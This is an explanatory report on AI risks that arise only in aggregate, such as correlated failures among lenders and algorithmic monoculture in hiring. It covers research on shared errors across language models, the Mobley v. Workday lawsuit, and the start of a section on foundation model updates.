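# AI risks that arise only when many lawful uses are taken together

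## How risk can be low in each use and high in the total

Aggregate risk arises from many uses of artificial intelligence (AI) together, and nobody can find it by assessing any one use alone. A bank that scores loan applications with an AI system may make few mistakes, keep good records and obey every rule. But if a hundred banks use the same system, they may all reject the same sound borrower or all misread the economy in the same month, and nobody could predict this from a single bank's records. Similar problems can arise when competing sellers let one company's software set their prices, or when organisations hand decisions to machines one at a time until few people remain who could take them back. Each step can be lawful, and lawmakers find such cases awkward because most AI law examines uses one by one.

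### Rules for one use at a time

Use-based regulation attaches duties to particular applications of AI, such as hiring or lending, and assesses each application separately. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) describes the Act's logic as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules", which the Act applies in four tiers. It bans the uses in the top tier, including social scoring by governments. The second tier, high-risk uses, includes software that sifts CVs, grades exams, scores borrowers or helps to run power and water networks (Teichmann, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*). Firms may sell and use these systems, but only with risk management, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems carry disclosure duties, so a chatbot has to make clear that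 it is a machine, and whoever makes a deepfake has to label it. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, counts as minimal-risk and has no mandatory duties under the Act.

In the Act, "risk" means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For a lender's scoring system, an assessor can ask how often it errs and how badly an error harms the applicant. But the legislators mostly assigned systems to risk tiers in advance by listing purposes, so a CV-sifting tool is normally high-risk however many customers it has. During the negotiations they also added separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models, which Ebers considers inconsistent with the rest of the scheme.

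There is a decent case for regulating the risks of applications rather than the technology itself. Ebers argues for this approach because it treats products with equivalent effects equally and the law does not need rewriting with each new technique. An assessor adds up harm across all the people whom one system affects. Ebers thinks this goes too far, since a grave injury to a few people can disappear in the average. But the total does not include harm from other systems.

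That edge is somewhat artificial, because several firms usually stand between a model's developer and the person the model affects. In the loan example, a developer trains a foundation model, a large model on which other firms build many different products (EU law calls it a "general-purpose AI model"). An application vendor turns it into a credit-assessment tool and sells the tool to lenders. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" of a model, the vendor is the "provider" of a system, and a lender that uses the tool in its own work is the "deployer". The applicant is approved or refused, and may never hear of the developer or the vendor.

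The chain also branches, since one foundation model can supply dozens of vendors and each vendor can supply dozens of lenders. One applicant may try several lenders in a week. Two lenders that bought from rival vendors can therefore depend on the same model without knowing it. Someone who reviews one lender's system learns little about which other lenders depend on the same model.

### A hundred lenders

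Suppose 100 lenders each use an AI system that has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, such as a fault that makes it reject a large class of creditworthy borrowers for several weeks. The expected number of lenders affected is 100 × 0.01, or one a year, whether they use 100 unrelated systems or all use the same one.

If 100 lenders use unrelated systems, about 37% of years pass without a failure, another 37% have exactly one, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is below one in ten million. If they all share a single system, 99 years in 100 pass without a failure on average, and in the remaining one all 100 lenders fail together. A course text from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compares the corresponding case in lending, where all borrowers default or none do, to the passengers of one aeroplane.

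Statisticians measure the difference with the variance, the average squared distance between the actual number of failures and the expected number. For failures that all have the same probability and the same pairwise correlation, it is:

Variance = n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of lenders (100) and p is the yearly chance that any one of them fails (0.01). The variance for a single lender is p(1 − p), and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two lenders. At ρ = 0, one lender's failure does not change the chance that the other fails, and at ρ = 1, either both fail in a given year or neither does. The bracket arises because each lender can fail together with any of the n − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds ρ. With 99 such pairings per lender, even a modest ρ accounts for most of the total variance.

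| Correlation ρ | Expected failures | Variance | Chance that no lender fails | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1 | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

*Credit risk assessment of fixed income portfolios*, by Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes, applies the same formula to bond failures. It uses a simple model in which, with probability ρ, the bonds either all fail or all survive, and otherwise each fails or survives independently. The last two columns of the middle row also come from this model. The variance does not depend on the choice of model, but the chance that all the bonds fail does. Another model with the same ρ could produce clusters of ten or twenty failures and almost never all 100, so a regulator who knew ρ exactly would still not know the worst case.

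Adding lenders does little to reduce this risk. Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes show that diversification can reduce risk only so far when failures are correlated. A pool of n bonds with correlation ρ has the same spread of losses as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent bonds. At ρ = 0.1, 100 lenders therefore spread risk only as well as about nine independent ones, and a million lenders only as well as about ten.

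Sharing is not necessarily a problem, because it leaves the expected number of failures unchanged. If each failure hurts only that lender's customers, and hurts them equally whatever happens at other lenders, then expected harm is the same in all three rows of the table, and sharing brings more years without a failure. Sharing may also improve quality. If the lenders pooled their testing budgets and cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.5%, expected failures would halve.

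The worry depends on harm growing faster than the number of failures, which seems likely in lending. If one lender's system breaks, a rejected borrower can go to another lender, but not if all of them break. If, for illustration, damage grows with the square of the number of failures in a year, expected damage is about 2 units with independent systems, 100 with a shared one, and 50 with the better-tested shared system. Each lender's own risk assessment is 1% in all three rows. Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes make a similar point about bonds, calling expected loss a misleading and dangerous proxy for risk because it leaves out how widely losses can vary.

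### Four forms of aggregate risk

Coinciding failure is one form of aggregate risk. The other forms need no failure at all.

In the simplest case, small harms add up. A regulator would not bother to pursue a service for wasting one minute of each customer's time, but across 60 million customers the loss is a million hours. An assessor who looks at one use can measure the lost minute, but also needs the number of customers to calculate the total.

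Decisions can also interact when one system's output becomes another's input. If two shops use pricing programs that match any price cut by the rival within seconds, neither shop can win customers by cutting, so neither cuts and prices stay high. Testing one of the programs against a rival with fixed prices would not reveal this effect, because it occurs only while both programs run. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists other possibilities of this kind, including groups of AI agents that keep repeating the information they received first and groups that split into opposing camps.

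Gradual change can cause harm by passing a threshold. A hospital that lets software read its routine scans still employs radiologists who can check the results. If every hospital does this for a decade, trainees may stop getting the practice they need to become radiologists, and eventually nobody may be left to check the software. The step that crosses the threshold can be no bigger than the steps before it. To catch it, an assessor would have to know how far the change had already gone and where the threshold was, and the location of the threshold is usually a guess.

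These forms can occur together, as when a pricing vendor with many customers makes their errors coincide and their prices interact. Distinguishing them still helps because the missing information is different for each: a count, a correlation, a pattern of responses, or a position relative to some limit.

A cumulative harm is a sum that can be calculated by multiplying the harm per use by the number of uses. A systemic harm depends on connections between the parts, so the same multiplication gives a wrong or incomplete answer. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably, but *Expert Assessment* (2025) draws roughly this distinction for the environment. Its working definition attributes systemic environmental risks more to interactions that emerge once AI is embedded in social and ecological systems than to the resources AI consumes directly. On that view, the harm from the electricity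 used by a billion queries is cumulative. If one popular crop-planning tool led farmers across a continent to plant the same variety, their shared exposure to a single pest would be systemic.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares definitions from complexity science, nuclear safety and finance, and finds two recurring ideas that help here. The harm reaches a large part of a whole system, and it spreads through interactions that nobody can fully predict. It also names the adoption of one central model across critical infrastructure as a level at which AI can create such a risk. Small harms that add up are therefore cumulative, while coinciding failures and interacting decisions are systemic. Gradual change tends to start as the one and turn into the other. In the lender example the border runs through the formula itself, where n and p are things one can count or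 test lender by lender and ρ describes a connection. (The AI Act uses "systemic risk" as a narrower legal term, for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models.)

### Small decisions and unnoticeable harms

This pattern is older than AI. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes the economist Alfred Kahn's 1966 essay on the "tyranny of small decisions" and describes the case that inspired it. In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way into Ithaca, New York, in bad weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so on good days people drove, flew or took the bus. The railway could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had travelled other ways in good weather.

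Kahn saw the problem as a mismatch in the size of decisions. Each traveller decided about one trip, assuming the train would still be there next time, while the railway had to make a single all-or-nothing decision based on the sum of those trips. If 100 consumers each choose x and the market responds with 100 times x, Kahn argued, they would not necessarily have voted for that larger outcome if asked. He proposed asking residents how much they would have pledged each year to keep the service and comparing that with what they spent on tickets. His own evidence that the pledges would have been larger was introspection, so the Ithaca case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of a market failure.

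*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, by the ecologist William Odum (1982), describes the same mechanism on a larger scale. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts. Nobody planned the loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have voted against it. He was also pessimistic about having a higher authority decide for the whole coast, because such agencies get caught up in their own procedures and end up leaving the decisions to lower levels by default.

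Kahn and Odum explain how an unwanted total comes about, while the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether the individual contributors do anything wrong when no one's share is noticeable. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) sets out his best-known case in detail. A thousand torturers each press a button that gives each of a thousand victims a shock too weak to feel. Together, the shocks leave every victim in agony for eight hours. Parfit held that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as someone who inflicts all thousand shocks on a single victim. One explanation is that tiny effects on a thousand people add up to a great deal of suffering. The other is based on what the group does together.

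In 1984 Parfit recommended the appeal to the group as less controversial. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft, he withdrew that recommendation and argued that the effects of single acts always suffice. The draft includes a milder case, closer to regulation, in which many drivers in a city like Los Angeles each fail to repair the purifier on their exhaust.

Small effects can add up steadily, or they can stop making a difference individually past a threshold, and the two cases are easy to confuse. Suppose many helpers each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. While the cart has room, each pint does equal good by giving every man one more drop. Once the cart is full, another pint spills and changes nothing. The same holds for harms. Where they simply add up, an assessor can find a single use's share by counting its tiny effect on millions of people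 instead of rounding it down to zero. Past a threshold, the assessor may correctly find that stopping any single use would make no difference, although all the uses together do great damage.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore such acts but disputes his supporting arguments, including the claim that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. AI cases can mostly avoid this dispute because a few cents added to a price or a minute of lost time is measurable whether or not anyone notices it. Parfit observed that trivial losses of money and time raise the same moral question with less controversy.

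McMahan's own objection bears more directly on how to assess a single use. He changes the torture case so that each of the thousand people still gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, but no two of them share a victim. A million people then suffer a faint annoyance and nobody suffers agony. Each person causes as much total pain as in the torture case, yet what they do seems far less serious. McMahan concludes that how serious a small harm is depends partly on how badly off its victim is from all sources combined, whether or not the people behind those sources are acting together. A lender whose system puts some applicants at a slight disadvantage therefore cannot tell from its own figures how serious that disadvantage is, because the answer depends partly on whether the other ninety-nine lenders are marking down the same people.

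## Why different firms' AI systems fail on the same cases

A hundred lenders' systems can fail on the same applicants for several reasons. The lenders may buy the same system, or different systems that share training data or a foundation model. Researchers call both situations algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one pathogen can wipe out a crop that everybody has planted. But systems with nothing in common can also fail on the same applicants because those applicants are hard to assess, and it is difficult to tell whether monoculture or the difficulty of the cases is the cause.

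Most of the research is on hiring, where an applicant applies to many firms and needs only one offer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies choosing among ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no job. If each company rejects a different pair, the error rate is still 20%, but every candidate gets at least one offer. Systemic exclusion is the rejection of the same person by every decision-maker in a market, and one company's error rate isn't enough to detect it.

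### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

Sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without the unexpected event that causes harm in the farming analogy, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or with an algorithm that both firms can get from the same vendor. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

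When two firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, the firm that hires second is at a disadvantage. The first firm hires the top-ranked applicant, and the second has to take the next one down. With its own evaluator, the second firm would often rank a different applicant first, and under fairly common assumptions, an applicant whom one evaluator ranks first is better on average than an applicant whom the other ranks second. The second firm can therefore make a better hire with its own evaluator, even if that evaluator is slightly less accurate than the shared algorithm.

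A small case shows how both firms can end up worse off. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for the human evaluators and about 2.17 for the algorithm. A human then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

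| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm hires better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, compared with the 1.241 it would have got if both had used human evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy there is some better algorithm with this effect, provided the rankings meet two conditions. One is the advantage of a first choice over a second choice described above. The other is that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Write V(A, H) for the value to a firm of using the algorithm against a rival with a human evaluator, and so on. If the algorithm is only as good as a human, a firm facing a rival that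 uses it would rather keep its own evaluator. Now improve the algorithm until that firm no longer minds which it uses. At that point:

V(A, A) = V(H, A) < V(H, H)

The inequality holds because the rival in V(H, A) is more accurate than the one in V(H, H). If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to use it, even though both would still be better off without it. Economists call this pattern Braess's paradox, after the discovery that a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

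The losses in the worked examples are small, and the one in the table is under half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a two-firm example with a loss of about 4%, and a three-firm example in which each firm's payoff falls from .552 to .551. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett-Luce, sharing makes no difference. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. Once the algorithm is much better than the humans, its accuracy outweighs the loss from sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. So the theorem shows that a more accurate tool need not produce better hiring overall, but it gives little reason to expect large losses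 for employers. Applicants can still lose out, because the average quality of hires can hold up while particular applicants get no job.

### Shared data and shared models

Competitors often use similar systems instead of identical ones. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if systems share components such as training data or a foundation model, more people will fail with all of them. To test it they needed a measure that would not simply go up when the systems were bad, so they divided the observed rate of total failure by the rate that independent failures would produce:

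H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail the same person about 0.1% of the time. If the actual figure is 1%, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence, is 10.

The first experiments used German credit records and US census data. The researchers trained models for several tasks, such as predicting whether somebody has a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people, and in the other, each model learned from a separate random sample of the same population. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two versions, but H was generally higher when the models had learned from the same people. There were exceptions, partly because few people fail with every model, which makes the ratio vary a lot. On the census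 data, H was also consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so an audit that compares only groups could miss most of the effect.

The results for foundation models were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers that judged from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some started from CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. The hypothesis predicts more shared failures among the classifiers built on CLIP, but the experiment found fewer. The researchers guess that the models without CLIP all learned the quirks of one small dataset, and that CLIP's much broader training reduced the effect of those quirks. If so, sharing a foundation model may lead to fewer shared failures than training only on the same small dataset.

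Shared failures were also more common when developers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. The same held for text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, produced about as many shared failures as full retraining, so the proportion of shared parameters does not reliably predict shared failures. A company that only writes prompts for a hosted model changes none of its parameters, which resembles the method with the most shared failures, but the experiments did not test prompting.

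### How often language models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether buying from different companies would help customers who worry about monoculture. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing site HuggingFace and the other, HELM, by Stanford. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. This avoids a problem with simpler measures, which also count shared right answers and so make any two good models look alike.

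| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 0.127 | 0.423 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.333 | 0.60 |

The chance rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most of HuggingFace's have nine. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. Some of this agreement is unsurprising. Two versions of Meta's Llama, for example, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. But when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

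A regression then estimated how much each possible reason contributed. On HuggingFace, two models from the same company agreed in their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, but accuracy had a much larger effect. The estimates imply about 13.5 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if they come from different companies. Buying the best models from two rival suppliers may therefore give less variety in errors than buying two mediocre models from the same supplier.

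The study also tested 20 models on a task closer to their commercial use, rating 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand and treated their own ratings as correct. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The models might have noticed something the human raters missed, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. The newest models in this test date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. If errors still become more correlated as accuracy rises, today's models make fewer errors, but those errors are more correlated across models.

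Correlated errors can also distort testing. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and if both would make the same mistake, the grader marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company. So a firm that checks its system with a second model may miss exactly the errors that its system shares with other firms' systems.

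### Twenty firms, one in five without an interview

Agreement between firms' models makes an applicant more likely to be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated markets in which every firm has the same job description, ranks the same CVs and interviews the top quarter. If firms ranked people independently at random, each applicant would have a 75% chance of missing out at any one firm, but only a 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, chance of missing out at all 20. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would all reject the same 75% of applicants.

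When the firms used language models drawn at random from the 20 in the study, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Twenty firms gave applicants only roughly as many chances as five or six independent firms would have. Exclusion was somewhat higher if all the models came from one company, or if each firm used one of the newest models, but both differences were small compared with the increase when every firm used the same model.

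The 0.3% comparison, however, assumes that firms choose candidates at random. Twenty careful recruiters would also agree, rightly, that a chef is a poor candidate for an accounting job. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable for this reason. The 20% therefore includes both people whom every model rightly passed over and people whom every model misjudged, and the interview test cannot separate them. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) raises the further concern that correlated biases in language models make exclusion rates in hiring unequal between people.

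### Failures in deployed systems

Evidence from products on the market supports the same conclusion, though it mostly covers recognition tasks. Toups and colleagues used an audit of commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The services recognised spoken commands, facial emotions, or whether a text was positive or negative. The audit covered three competing services for each task and 11 datasets in all, with yearly results from 2020 to 2022. On one set of spoken digits, the three services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If those failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. On every dataset, cases where all three services failed and cases where all three succeeded were both more common than independence would predict.

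Improving the services did little for the users whom all of them failed. Amazon's service, for example, became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on one set of reviews in a year. It fixed 78 cases that all three services had got wrong, but its new errors created another 78 such cases. Across all the improvements in the audit, cases that every other service also got wrong made up 27% of the possible gains but only about 10% of the actual ones. A company has no particular reason to look for these cases, since it cannot see its competitors' results and its own average improves just as much if it fixes easier ones.

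Human judges do not necessarily vary more than AI models. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did. Whether AI adds correlation therefore depends on how much human judges already agreed. But for the darkest skin tones, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and for the lightest, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

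*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides field data on 3 million applicants whose 4 million applications were all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a recommendation to reject from all ten, more than chance would produce. The study also found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening adversely affected their group by US legal standards. The 4% is far below the simulation's 20%, but the two are not comparable because these applicants chose where to apply, the jobs differed, and a recommendation is not yet a decision. The result still shows that the effect occurs outside simulations, and 4% can be many people when one vendor screens millions of applications.

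### Hard cases or shared flaws

All these comparisons depend on how often the models would be expected to fail together if their errors were independent. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so the simple baseline, which multiplies the two error rates, predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. If their errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty, both will be wrong on about 15%, even if the models have no flaw in common.

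Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on this. One of them, Nikhil Garg, also worked on the Kim study, and Raghavan is a co-author of the 2021 hiring model, so this is a criticism from inside the field. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to score exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and two properties for each question, a difficulty term d and a term a for how well the question separates strong models from weak ones:

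Probability of a correct answer = Φ(a · θ + d)

Here Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a higher d means an easier question. Any agreement that remains after this adjustment counts as evidence of monoculture. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the adjustment also accounts for especially tempting wrong answers. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

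That could mean there was never much monoculture on HELM. But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will label those questions hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with income predictions. They trained 40 random forests, which should resemble each other, yet the forests appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added other types of model that succeeded where the forests failed. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so no statistical test can establish whether there is a monoculture without a judgement about which similarities to expect.

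Jo and colleagues leave the question open for HELM. On HuggingFace, where the models are more varied, two clusters remained that neither overall accuracy nor subject matter could explain. These clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a common contributor or development pipeline, and they conclude that some monoculture exists there. Kim and colleagues' raw figures describe how often models err alike, but they do not measure how much of that agreement comes from shared components.

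Toups and colleagues also considered whether difficulty explains the shared failures. Systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion human raters disagreed about, which suggests that difficulty matters, but they also failed together on some images that nearly all raters found clear. Difficulty could explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times harder than average. Toups and colleagues also argue that how hard a case is depends on who is judging it, and that a person whom every system fails is no better off if the reason was difficulty. They are right about the harm, but the cause still affects which remedy could work. A second supplier whose system was trained on different data might help with cases that are hard only for systems trained on the same data, but no second supplier will help with cases that are hard for any conceivable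 system.

*Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold from November 2026, examines whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that seldom all fail on the same person. When an error comes from chance in the training process, such as the random starting point, training again on the same data can help. For a class of stable training methods, the probability that all the models fail on the same person then shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

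In other cases the fault lies in the data. Imagine a small group of qualified applicants who make up a share p of the population and happen to be missing from the training sample. No amount of retraining will teach a model to recognise them. With t times a baseline sample of n people, the chance that the group is missing is:

(1 − p)^(tn)

A random baseline sample of a thousand people has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. Getting that chance below 1% takes roughly 4.6 times as much data. The paper proves that, in the worst case, some such increase in data is unavoidable. A vendor that trains a new model for each customer may therefore reduce the random part of shared failure without helping the people missing from its data.

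### Who gets the jobs

The interview simulation left out the fact that firms with unfilled vacancies lower their standards or make more offers, and that one person can take only one job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analysed a market with these features and reached conclusions that are in some respects more favourable to monoculture. Each applicant has a true value v, which firms estimate with some error X. If the firms share one estimate, an applicant gets a job when v + X exceeds their common cut-off. If they estimate separately, only one firm's estimate has to exceed the cut-off, so the outcome depends on v plus the largest of the errors.

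When firms make many separate estimates, almost everybody gets a lucky score somewhere, so firms have to set a higher cut-off than they would with one shared estimate to avoid hiring too many people. Since the number of vacancies is fixed, monoculture changes which people end up without a job but not how many.

Firms do better with separate estimates of applicants. Provided very large errors are rare enough, an applicant's highest score separates strong from weak applicants almost perfectly as the number of firms grows, even if each score alone is unreliable. When firms share a score, they all repeat the same error, so they reject some strong applicants and accept weaker ones. But the applicants who are accepted are better off with a shared score, because anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can choose a favourite. With separate estimates, people often have to take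 whichever firm happened to score them well. A shared score also reduces the advantage of sending more applications, which helps people who cannot send many.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with their language models, in simulated markets of 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. Successful applicants got jobs highest on their own preference lists when all firms used the same model, and lowest when firms chose at random. Applying to all 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

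The results for firms were less predictable. In a smaller market where the researchers had rated every applicant by hand, the worst arrangement with language models was for all firms to rely on one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. But firms did best when each used one of the newest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection. The newer models were accurate enough to make up for the added correlation. An employer would therefore have good reason to choose the best model available, regardless of its effect on correlation.

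This only partly answers the worry about exclusion. When the number of jobs is fixed, it shows that counting the people who get nothing is a poor way to measure the harm of monoculture. Lending is different, because a bank that wrongly refuses one borrower need not lend to another instead, so shared errors can leave more people without credit. In medical diagnosis, patients do not compete with each other, so no other patient gains when a tumour is missed. Peng and Garg also note that their results do not address biases, such as racial ones, that monoculture could spread across a market.

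### What is wrong with rejection everywhere

Even if somebody has to go without a job, it may be worse for one algorithm to decide who. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, attribute the problem to arbitrariness on a large scale. On their view, an employer whose software marks people down for an irrelevant detail in a CV makes a silly decision, but this alone is usually not a moral concern. It becomes one when the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, operate in many places, because the same detail may then shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

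Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper gives one account of why it matters how widely a person is refused. It draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people in a just society must be able to relate to each other as equals. One refusal changes little in a person's life, but refusal by every employer takes away the freedom to choose an occupation and, with it, some of the person's standing among fellow citizens. On this account, the harm rises sharply as the person comes close to losing the last option.

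Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. They find that considerations about people's agency count partly for monoculture and partly against it. They take more seriously the objection that monoculture loses information that separate assessments would have provided, but they do not think it is decisive either.

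In Peng and Garg's model, when many firms hire independently, the people left without work are almost exactly those with the lowest value to employers. They are excluded as completely as people rejected by a shared algorithm, and some of them would have done better under one, because its mistakes occasionally favour them. If the only wrong were total exclusion from work, it would not be specific to monoculture, and Anderson's concern would apply at least as strongly to an accurate market. Monoculture also excludes some capable people because every firm repeats the same error. Creel and Hellman's argument therefore depends on the exclusion being both broad and arbitrary, and it is weak against a shared system that makes very few mistakes.

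The concern is somewhat stronger over time than in the model, which covers a single round of hiring. Someone misjudged by one recruiter may meet a better one next year, but an error in a shared system can recur in each application until the vendor corrects it. This is one reason some researchers want firms to randomise part of their decisions. An applicant rejected everywhere also learns little, because a hundred refusals from one faulty system look the same as a hundred separate judgements.

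### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California raises some of these issues. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, submitted more than 100 applications to companies that used the software company Workday's hiring platform, and all of them rejected him, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by age, race and disability. Since Workday is not the employer, the court first had to decide whether he could sue it at all. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found no support for treating Workday as an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

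In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported the court's holding that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", which was the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen people. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against facially neutral practices that hurt older people more. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the California district court rejected it in 2017.

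On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, and that it made none of the decisions itself. It also says that the three features in dispute came from two companies, learned from different data, and work only as each customer enables and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

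This defence disputes that there was one common system, which is the question the research on shared components tries to answer. If customers' settings changed the results little, thousands of employers may have been applying nearly the same policy, but if the settings changed them a great deal, a shared vendor need not have meant shared rejections. The number of Mobley's rejections cannot settle this, because each could have had a different reason. One would need to compare the scores that the same people received from different employers, much as Bommasani and colleagues did in 2026 with the other vendor's records.

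Even a victory for Mobley would address only part of the problem, because his claims concern protected groups. Someone rejected by every employer's software because of an odd CV layout would have no such claim if these rejections didn't fall on a particular race, sex or age group. The experiments on census data suggest that such people exist, since failures there coincided more for individuals than for racial groups. The court has yet to decide whether the wider classes can proceed. The hearing is set for March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

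## Foundation model updates that change every dependent product at once

Measurements of shared errors usually treat each model as fixed, but providers change their models every few weeks. An update can change every product built on the model, sometimes without any customer changing its own software, so the errors those products share may change within a day.

### How a change reaches a product

A vendor's loan-assessment tool normally relies on a foundation model that runs on the model provider's servers. The tool sends each application there with some instructions, and the servers send back an answer. The provider controls everything on its side of that connection, and a change there can alter the answer in four main ways.

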